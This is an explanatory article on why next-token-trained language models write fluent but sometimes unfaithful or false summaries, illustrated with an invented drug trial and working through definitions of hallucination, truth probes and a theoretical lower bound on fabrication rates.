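# Why language models are trained for plausible text rather than accurate text, and what that means for the summaries they write

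## Plausible, accurate and faithful: three standards for a summary

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to summarise documents such as reports, contracts and meeting notes. The summary nearly always reads well, but it may not match the document, and even a summary that matches the document may not be true.

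### From a prompt to a summary

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Writing a paragraph of summary takes about a hundred of these steps. If the text so far is "The trial lasted eight", a well-trained model gives "weeks" and "months" high probabilities and "bananas" almost none, whether or not there was a trial.

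*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model more abstractly, as a probability distribution over whole texts. Any such distribution determines the probability of each continuation of any opening passage, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that came next in the text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using worked examples, human preferences between answers, and automatic rewards. Developers aim some of post-training at reducing false statements, but pretraining has no such aim. A diagram in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum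 and colleagues, 2026) labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

The assistant's software joins the user's document and request into a single prompt, and the model writes the summary as a continuation of that text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early large study of errors in summaries, included a model that was given only the document and a cue such as "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"). Today's assistants use a written instruction instead of the cue. The document makes its own names, numbers and topics far more probable in the summary, but everything the model learned in training also affects the probabilities, and no step in the generation loop itself compares a finished sentence with the document.

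### An invented trial and five summaries of it

Take this short source, meaning the document that a user has supplied. It is invented, and no such trial took place.

> A trial of a new drug enrolled 212 adults. Pain fell 12% among those who took the drug. The difference from placebo was not statistically significant. The sponsor has postponed funding for a second phase until March.

"Not statistically significant" roughly means that chance alone could easily have produced a gap that large between the drug and the placebo. So the 12% is weak evidence that the drug has any effect.

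A summary sentence is plausible if it is likely as text in its context, accurate if it is true of the world, and faithful if the source supports it. In the table below, we assume that the trial note is correct and that the trial ran for twelve weeks, though the note gives no duration.

| What the sentence does | Summary sentence | Faithful? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the source | In a trial of 212 adults, pain fell 12% among those who took the drug, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. | Yes | Yes |
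| Contradicts the source | In a trial of 212 adults, the drug reduced pain significantly more than placebo. | No | No |
| Adds a false detail | Pain fell 12% over eight weeks among those who took the drug, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. | No | No |
| Adds a true detail | Pain fell 12% among those who took the drug, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant; people on placebo in pain trials often report less pain too. | No | Yes |
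| Drops the qualification | The drug reduced pain by 12% in a trial of 212 adults. | No | Unknown |

All five are plausible. Nothing in the wording of any of them would make a reader stop.

The "eight weeks" is a fabrication, a specific and plausible detail with no basis in the source or in fact. This kind of error is to be expected, because trial reports usually give a duration, which makes a sentence that includes one likely. The error in the last row is harder to catch because both of its numbers are in the source. The source leaves open whether the drug had any effect, but the summary attributes the whole 12% to the drug. This is an overgeneralisation, a claim broader or more certain than the one in the source.

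Even the faithful sentence leaves out the deferred funding. A patient might not need that information, but an investor would. Faithfulness only concerns what a summary includes, so a faithful summary can still omit the one thing its reader needed.

A statement in a summary can meet any one of the three standards while failing the other two. "Eight weeks" is plausible but neither accurate nor faithful. If the source said, because of a typing error, that pain fell "112%", a summary that repeated the figure would be faithful. It would also be inaccurate, since pain cannot fall by more than 100%, and implausible for much the same reason. "Zinc has atomic number 30" in the middle of the summary would be accurate, but it would be unfaithful because the source doesn't support it, and implausible because it is very unlikely to appear there.

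*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from researchers at Meta, gives the example of a document that states the wrong location for the 2024 Summer Olympics. When the user asks where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. That is plausible and accurate, but it is the wrong answer because the user asked what the document says. Similarly, someone proofreading a draft needs a summary that keeps its mistakes, because a model that silently corrects them hides what the proofreader is looking for.

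### Copying and rephrasing

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary restates the source in new words. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) rate abstractive summaries as more prone to error, since each rephrasing can change the meaning. But copied sentences can also mislead. "Pain fell 12% among those who took the drug" appears word for word in the trial note, yet on its own it misleads almost as badly as the last row of the table.

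Chat assistants mostly rephrase, largely because of the loop described above. At every step the software picks from the model's whole vocabulary and can depart from the source's sentences, so to copy a long sentence exactly it has to pick the matching token every time. Short summaries also leave little room for copying, because a document's main point is often spread over several sentences. Maynez and colleagues chose to study one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles partly because copying a sentence from the article does not work for these summaries.

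Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, measured how much language models rephrase when they summarise. They had five openly downloadable models write very short summaries of some 35,600 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine, and calculated the share of two-word sequences in each summary that did not occur in the abstract. The share was 74% to 82% for the models and 86% for researchers' summaries of the same papers, so the models rephrased heavily but stayed closer to the original wording than the researchers did. The prompt included five human-written examples, which may have pushed the models towards rephrasing.

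*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, and found that the models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did.

Copying and rephrasing are two ends of a scale, and developers can move a model along it. *BLooP*, for example, steers a model towards word pairs that occur in the source. *BLooP* (2026) reports that summaries in its tests became substantially more faithful and somewhat less original in wording, and that human readers found them no harder to read.

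### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Researchers call unsupported statements hallucinations and, following Maynez and colleagues, sort those in summaries into two classes. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not in the source. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as neither.

Their leading example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both the name and the office, but the system joined them wrongly, so the error is intrinsic. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. A third placed the election in 2016. That date is correct, but it is also extrinsic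 because the article doesn't give it.

Later writers have defined the terms more precisely. In Alansari and Luqman's survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from the source, whether or not it is true. By these definitions, the trial sentence with "significantly more than placebo" is intrinsic. "Eight weeks" and the remark about people on placebo are both extrinsic, though one is false and the other true.

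The sentence that drops the qualification is hard to classify. It misrepresents the source's material, so the 2020 definition covers it, but it does not flatly contradict any statement in the source, so a checker using the newer wording could miss it. A pure omission belongs to neither class, because both describe words that are in the summary.

Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a summary is at fault for adding true information that its source lacks. They themselves accepted such additions when they were correct and made the summary better. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they could improve a summary. The 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues provides some evidence for this view. It used five collections of documents. The instructions forbade outside information for four of them, but invited explanations of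 technical terms for the fifth, a set of science news summaries. When checkers used the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average only on the fifth set, and their scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside knowledge. On this account, people tend to add context on purpose, while a model's additions are more often fabrications, and a check against the source alone cannot distinguish between them.

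That makes the user's instruction the natural tie-breaker. Even so, adding a true statement has a drawback when the summary has to replace the document. The remark about placebo and the "eight weeks" look alike, and a reader who has only the source can't confirm either.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, through summarisation. It is now used loosely for any fluent falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination because it contradicts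 the passage, while a researcher who studies general question answering may not, because it is true.

Their remedy is to make every evaluator declare three things: what counts as true for the task, what part of that the model could see, and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false according to the declared reference. This definition is clearer, but it is awkward for summaries because the scheme also allows a verdict of "unknown". If the source is the only reference, "eight weeks" is unknown rather than false. Read literally, the definition therefore doesn't count a textbook fabrication as a hallucination unless the evaluator adds facts from outside the source to the reference.

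Bang and colleagues instead define hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treat truth as a separate subject, which they call factuality. Under this definition, an outdated answer that matches the training data is wrong but not a hallucination. They also redefine the two classes. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's input or lack support in it, while extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. "Eight weeks", which was extrinsic under the 2020 definitions, therefore becomes intrinsic.

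A third camp defines hallucination by the model's confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that the word should mean a confident error, so "I don't know" never counts. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors: 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work.

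Replacing the word "hallucination" has not helped much. NIST, the US national standards agency, prefers "confabulation", which its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses for both confident falsehoods and output that diverges from the input. Kim and colleagues use the same word only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also takes seriously the philosophical objection that to hallucinate is to misperceive, and a language model is not misperceiving anything because it is indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues (2026) avoid the argument by proving their results for an abstract set of errors, which can be defined in any way.

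Anyone reading a published error rate needs to know which standard it uses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition determines what a test measures. Of the five trial sentences, four fail a strict check against the source, but only two fail a check against the world, and a third, which credits the drug with the whole 12%, cannot be settled without another trial.

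## How next-token training scores text

Whether a model writes the faithful sentence about the drug trial or the one with "eight weeks" in it depends on the probabilities it gives to tokens. Those probabilities come mostly from pretraining, which repeats one small step an enormous number of times.

### One training step

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Funding was deferred to March". Software splits it into tokens, here roughly one per word, and replaces each with a number. Given "Funding was deferred to", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1, and in this example "March" gets 0.60.

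The training software then looks up the token that came next in the text, which was "March". The model gave "March" a probability of 0.60, so the loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of 0.60, which is 0.51. The loss would have been zero at a probability of 1, 1.20 at 0.30, and 4.61 at 0.01. The loss is therefore large when the model nearly rules out the token that comes next.

Finally, the software adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine its output. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The adjustment pushes the score of "March" up in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is 0.40 if "March" had a probability of 0.60, and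 0.70 if it had 0.30. Every other token's score goes down in proportion to its own probability. In practice, the software averages these pushes over a very large number of positions before it changes the weights.

Nobody has to label the text. Course notes from Calvin University explain that the next word is already there, so developers can train on a large part of the internet. Without labelling, though, nobody judges during scoring whether a sentence is true. Developers can favour encyclopaedias over gossip sites when they choose the training text, but they make that choice before scoring starts.

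### The loss over a whole text

By the chain rule of probability, the probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gives "to" 0.80 after "Funding was deferred", and then gives "March" 0.60, the two tokens together get 0.48. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the losses of 0.22 and 0.51 add up to 0.73, the negative logarithm of 0.48. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all $N$ tokens of the training text:

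$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The lower this number, the more probability the model gives to the training text as a whole. Statisticians call this way of fitting a model maximum-likelihood estimation, and Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining in those terms.

The loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If $p$ is the distribution that the text comes from, the expected loss splits into two parts:

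$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and training does not change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the text, and it is zero only when the two match.

Suppose that "funding was deferred to" continues with "March" in 60% of documents, "April" in 32% and "May" in 8%. The entropy is 0.873. A half-trained model that gives the three months probabilities of 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08 has an average loss of 1.077, and the extra 0.204 is the divergence. Training can remove the divergence by moving the model's probabilities to 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, but it cannot lower the average loss any further. A model that put all its probability on "March" would do far worse, because its loss would be infinite whenever a document continued with "April"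 or "May".

So the ideal model under this loss produces each continuation as often as it occurs in the training text. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can fail by this standard without ever stating a falsehood. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" has a very high loss because it gives zero probability to nearly everything people have written.

### True and false sentences earn the same score

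The symbols in these formulas stand only for tokens, counts and probabilities, not for the trial, its sponsor or the date the money arrives.

Two web pages about the same trial might give different dates, one correctly saying March and the other wrongly saying May. If the model gives each month a probability of 0.30, each page adds a loss of 1.20 at that token, and training on it raises the score of its own month by the same amount. The facts can affect the result only through what people wrote. If twenty sites copied the correct page and nobody copied the other, "March" ends up with a much higher score, but "May" would if the mistake had spread instead.

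In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities of the correct solution and all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

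The result depended on the kind of errors in the text. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it received 48.8%, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in length. Models of up to about 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. A similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs replaced every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on in half of the text, and the models did not favour the true versions either.

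A model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as the true one, but random errors are hard to predict from the problem. This probably explains much of the difference, though Krestnikov's attempts to identify a mechanism failed, and the preference shifted toward the truth and away from one consistent false rule for reasons that remain unclear. The 59% is also a much weaker preference than earlier methods would suggest. In the same model, the correct solution wins 87% of the time when compared with only one wrong solution at a time, but this is largely because the wrong solutions split their probability among themselves.

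The percentages come from small models and mostly artificial problems, so they won't carry over to a commercial assistant, but they fit the formula well. Krestnikov concludes that in these settings the objective has no inherent "truth compass". Training tends to cancel out scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that many people make in the same way.

### How a probability becomes a sentence

When a trained model writes, the simplest way for the software to pick each token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. The alternative is sampling, which picks at random, giving each token a chance equal to the probability the model assigned it.

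Suppose the trial note is now in the prompt, and the model has reached "funding was deferred to". Because the date in the note is March, the model assigns "March" a probability of 0.92, but "May" still has 0.08. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "March" if it falls below 0.92 and "May" otherwise. Over a hundred runs, about eight summaries will contain "May". The sampling worked correctly in those eight runs, since a probability of 0.08 means writing "May" 8% of the time. The model then continues from the text with "May" in it, so the rest of the summary will probably fit that date.

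Small chances of error add up. If a summary contained ten details, each with an independent 8% chance of coming out wrong, 57% of summaries would contain at least one mistake. (Real errors are not independent, and a good current model is usually much surer than this of a date that is in front of it.)

Developers can change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. According to lecture slides from Vassar College (2025), a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, 1 is ordinary sampling, and higher values flatten the probabilities towards pure randomness. The slides give a temperature of 0.7 for ChatGPT's web interface. The effect on the example above is as follows.

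| Temperature | Chance of "March" | Chance of "May" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 (unmodified) | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% |

Temperature only changes how strongly the software favours the likelier tokens. A low temperature therefore improves accuracy when the right token is already the most probable one, as it is here. But if the model gave "May" 0.55 and "March" 0.45, greedy decoding would write "May" every time, while ordinary sampling would write the correct "March" in 45% of runs.

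Kalai and colleagues note that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration. When a well-pretrained model gives a token a probability of 8%, not just in this summary but across all text, that token comes next about 8% of the time. The model is calibrated to the text, so where the text is often wrong, a perfectly calibrated model is wrong equally often. Post-training can disturb this calibration.

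### Why the grammar is nearly always right

Models learn grammar more reliably than facts, even though the same loss teaches both, mainly because grammatical patterns are repeated more often. Kalai and colleagues contrast recurring regularities such as grammar, which a model can learn almost without error, with one-off details, which it can't. Every sentence in the training text is an example of how English words fit together, but perhaps only one states when a particular sponsor will resume funding.

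Learning general patterns of language lowers the total loss far more than learning a rare fact does. A model that has learned nothing about the sponsor, but has learned that a month belongs after "deferred to", might give each of the twelve months the same probability. Its loss on "March" would be 2.48, so learning that one date would lower the total loss by about 2.5. An improvement in grammar or style that lowered the loss by just 0.01 per token would lower the total by ten billion across a trillion tokens. Models still memorise many rare facts, because they have room for them.

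A sentence with a wrong date still reads smoothly, because knowing that a month belongs there is part of fluency. The model has learned what kind of word goes in that position, how people usually phrase such a sentence and what tone a trial report takes, and it can use all of this without having learned the date. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) says that models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Readers who take polish as a sign of care are relying on a habit that works reasonably well for human authors, who tend to write vaguely about things they don't know.

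### Indifferent to truth, but not opposed to it

The common summary that language models are trained to sound right rather than be right is a fair description of the formula. It doesn't follow that a model writes true sentences only by luck.

Predicting text often requires getting facts right. Most documents that say "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris", so a model that has learned the fact has a lower loss than one that hasn't. The last line of a worked calculation is hard to predict without doing the calculation. If a trial report opens by saying it enrolled 212 patients, its conclusion usually repeats that number, and a model that copies it will predict the conclusion better. So pretraining gives a model some practice at agreeing with earlier text, which is much of what a faithful summary needs. However, conclusions also introduce new material, and a model learns to predict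 that too.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater took a harsher view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and that if it has something like intentions, these come from its design, which is meant to produce text that passes for human writing. Either way, they conclude, the output shows no concern for truth, and they call it "soft bullshit". They are more tentative about calling it "hard bullshit", which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They accept that true sentences will often be the likelier ones, but reply that a human bullshitter can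 also be right more often than chance. They apply the label to a model's true sentences as well as its false ones, which is partly why they prefer it to "hallucination", a word that suggests something unusual happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

They are right on that last point, as the "May" example shows, but it is less clear whether "bullshit" is the right word. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt treats deception about the speaker's "enterprise" as essential to bullshit, and soft bullshit does not require that deception. Indifference is also normally an attitude, and a program may have no attitudes.

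Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by asking whether anything checks that an answer to a factual question is true before the user gets it, instead of asking about the software's attitude to truth. If nothing does, the software is bullshitting in a sense that requires no mind. This version of the charge fits bare next-token generation well. It no longer applies once a developer adds a working check against a reliable source, so it describes a particular piece of software and not language models in general.

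Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, rejects the charge altogether, arguing that the critique has implausible implications and incoherent aims, and that earlier replies either failed to answer it on its own terms or answered it only in part. Routledge draws on philosophical accounts of what it means for an artefact to have a function, and also makes the practical objection that the rhetoric of bullshit hinders good teaching about these tools. In *Output first*, a talk on the same debate, Wyatt keeps the word "bullshit" but would apply it based on the quality of a model's output rather than on Frankfurt's account.

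Wyatt's approach has an obvious appeal for someone reading a summary, since a correct summary is still correct if it came from a process that doesn't aim for accuracy. But because of that process, the reader should expect any mistakes to read as well as everything else. The 2024 argument also relies heavily on next-word prediction, and today's assistants get further training that partly rewards correct answers.

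### Signals of truth inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones at all. When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied model). Researchers collect these numbers for sentences known to be true or false and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They call this sum a probe, and if it also separates new true and false sentences, they say that the model has a "truth direction".

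Some directions in a model's internal activations track correctness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes one from the average difference between examples, using fifty labelled cases and no further training. It also cites work by Burns and colleagues showing that models can carry this signal even when they generate the wrong answer. A model can therefore have some information about whether its sentences are true.

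*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a loss that doesn't measure truth can still produce such a signal because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

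Researchers tested the idea by training a very small model. Each training example stated two facts, either both correct or both filled in at random, and 99% of the examples were correct. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the right answer even where the text gave a random one. After about 7,500 batches, it developed an internal signal that separated true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, it stopped predicting a correct second fact after a false first one, which lowered its loss.

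Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In about 2,900 news articles, pairs of events marked as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a merger that an article accurately reports as cancelled would be marked as false.

An experiment on a full-sized model, Llama3-8B, is more convincing. A probe of its internal numbers separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. The model gave the correct answer to a factual question 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting the internal numbers along the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

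This result complicates both sides of the bullshit debate. The model carries information about truth, and that information affects what it writes. But the model learned in pretraining to use that information to predict text rather than to tell the truth, and when the surrounding text is false, the better prediction is often another false statement.

The signals also have limits. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The probes were almost perfect on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But in some early layers, a probe that had learned from such statements labelled true negated statements false and false ones true, so it was picking up the form of the sentence. Just asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found.

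Probes did worse on statements that needed several steps. One task listed five cities and stated how many were in a given country. A probe trained on that task scored 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Probes did well on arithmetic with one operation and badly on arithmetic with two or three. The signal may still exist in a form that a simple weighted sum can't find, and larger models may do better. But summaries often have to combine figures from different parts of a document, and Poulis and colleagues found the signal least reliable on this kind of statement.

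The signal also depends on which facts the model has learned. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that in small models, a single direction captured less of the available signal as the share of facts the model couldn't produce rose. This matters for private documents, because a model has no stored knowledge of when an unpublished trial's funding will resume. The prompt can partly make up for that. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement changed how a probe classified it. Such a signal might therefore catch "May" when the date in the note is March, but "eight weeks" would be harder to catch because the trial's length isn't in the note.

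## Why fabrication follows even from error-free training text

Half of the solutions in Krestnikov's training text were wrong, and as expected, the models gave wrong solutions a large share of the probability. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training text well will write some false statements even if every statement in that text is true. For certain kinds of fact, their theorem gives a minimum rate of false statements.

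This is hard to prove because some models never make errors. The model that always writes "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites a random document from its error-free training text. Both do badly at pretraining's task, the second because it gives no probability to true statements that aren't in that text. A model that matched the distribution of the text perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of text to learn from. The theorem is therefore about ordinary models, which learn the distribution approximately from a limited sample.

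### The "Is it valid?" problem

The proof compares writing an answer with a seemingly easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues call this second task the Is-It-Valid problem.

Ignoring leap years, a question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Suppose a long test contains many such questions with the answers filled in. Half of the answers are valid and appear in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are errors, with each of the 364 wrong dates equally likely. The task is to label every answer "valid" or "error", and someone who guesses will mislabel half of them.

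Any language model can take this test without extra training, because it already gives a probability to every possible answer. An answer is labeled "valid" if the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of wrong answers. For birthdays, this threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%.

A model that has learned Einstein's birthday gives 14 March nearly all of the probability and every other date much less than 0.27%, so it labels all of the Einstein answers correctly. If a person never appeared in the training text, the model might give every date the same probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. It then labels every date an error, including the correct ones, which make up half of the test. Its misclassification rate is therefore 50%, no better than guessing.

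### The bound

The theorem links the two tasks:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}\;-\;\frac{\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|}\;-\;\delta$$

The left side is the model's error rate, the probability that an answer it writes is wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ on the right is the model's misclassification rate on the Is-It-Valid test. The error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate minus two correction terms.

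The first correction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the formula, $\mathcal{V}_c$ is the set of valid answers to question $c$, and $\mathcal{E}_c$ is the set of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is 2/364, or 0.55%.

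The second correction, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own answers that it assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of answers in the training text that it does. If the model assigns a probability above 0.27% to 80% of the answers in the training text and to 90% of the answers it writes, then $\delta$ is 10 percentage points.

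For the person the model has never come across, suppose the text always gives a date for such people. Twice the misclassification rate is 100%, the first correction is 0.55%, and $\delta$ is zero because no answer is above the threshold in either case. The bound is therefore 99.45%, close to the true error rate of 364/365, or 99.73%.

The model that always writes "I don't know" also mislabels every correct date. But everything it writes is above the threshold and none of the dates in the text are, so $\delta$ is 100% and the bound drops below zero. This model can avoid errors under the theorem only because it is so badly calibrated.

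### Why the bound holds

A model can mislabel an answer in two ways, and each leads to errors when the model writes.

The model labels a wrong date "valid" when it gives that date a probability above 1/364, which means it writes the date more than once in every 364 answers on average. In the test, errors make up half the answers and are split evenly among the 364 wrong dates, so each wrong date makes up only 1/728 of the answers to its question. The mislabelled dates therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's answers as of the test.

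The model may also label a right answer "error", which happens when it gives that answer a probability of 1/364 or less. Suppose 20% of the answers in the training text have probabilities this low. They make up 10% of the test, because valid answers fill only half of it. If the model is calibrated, 20% of what it writes also falls at or below this threshold. Each question has at most two valid answers, so valid answers can account for at most 2/364, or about 0.55 percentage points, of that 20%. At least 19.45 points must therefore be wrong answers. The share of errors is again about twice the share of the test that the model mislabels, and adding the two cases gives the bound.

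Most fabrication happens because people write many true statements that a model has no way to predict. A calibrated model has to write low-probability statements as often as people do, and far more of the statements it could choose are false than true.

### Why training lowers the calibration term

The bound would mean little if $\delta$ were usually large. But if $\delta$ is not zero, a simple adjustment to the model would lower its cross-entropy loss.

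The adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same number $s$, then rescales all of the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let $A$ be the set of answers above the threshold, $q(A)$ the share of the model's answers that belong to it, and $p(A)$ the share of the text's answers that do. After the adjustment the loss is

$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(s\,q(A)+1-q(A)\bigr)$$

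At $s=1$, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is $q(A)-p(A)$, which has size $\delta$. If the slope isn't zero, moving $s$ slightly in one direction would lower the loss.

In the example with 90% and 80%, the slope is 0.10, so lowering $s$ reduces the loss. At $s=0.44$ the model's share falls to 80%, matching the text, and the loss is 0.044 lower. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$.

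This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold, whereas calibration in the usual sense requires a match at every level of probability. A model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability also has a $\delta$ of zero. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some answers over others.

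### Birthdays and the singleton rate

To get a number from the bound, we need to know how often a model would fail the Is-It-Valid test. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for what they call arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is random and can't be inferred from the answers to others. For example, even a very capable model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, however many others it knows.

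The error rate therefore depends on how often a question concerns someone whose birthday was not in the training text. Nobody can count these people directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they will come up, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose you collect a pile of birthday statements at random, and 20% of them are about people who appear only once in the pile. If you take out one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the pile doesn't mention the same person. So the next statement you collect has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. This chance is called the "missing mass", and Turing's estimate of it is the share of the sample that occurs exactly once.

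For training text this share is the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. (Examples that say "I don't know" don't count as singletons.) With $N$ training examples, a singleton rate of $\text{sr}$ and at least $K$ wrong answers to every question, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

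If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The guaranteed minimum depends on the sample size. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 18.0% with a hundred million birthday statements but only 7.7% with one million, because the last term in the bound subtracts 11.8 percentage points for the smaller sample.

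The errors in the proof come from people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The proof uses the singletons only to estimate how many such people to expect. It doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model with enough capacity can memorise a date it has seen once.

The proof also gives an upper limit on how often a calibrated model has to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learning method that memorises every answer in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random, abstaining as often as the text does. This method is perfectly calibrated, and for large samples its error rate is no higher than the singleton rate. So for arbitrary facts, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is roughly the singleton rate.

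Capitals are different because there are only about 200 countries, and a large collection of text names each capital many times. The singleton rate is therefore close to zero, and the theorem sets only a negligible minimum. Einstein's birthday also appears many times, so models seldom get it wrong.

The paper's first example is Adam Kalai's own birthday. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. Three chat assistants also each gave a wrong title and a wrong year for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All of these models had been through post-training, so the examples illustrate the kind of error but don't test the theorem.

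### Other causes of error

Missing facts are one reason a model might fail the Is-It-Valid test, and Kalai and colleagues describe four more. The main bound applies whatever the reason.

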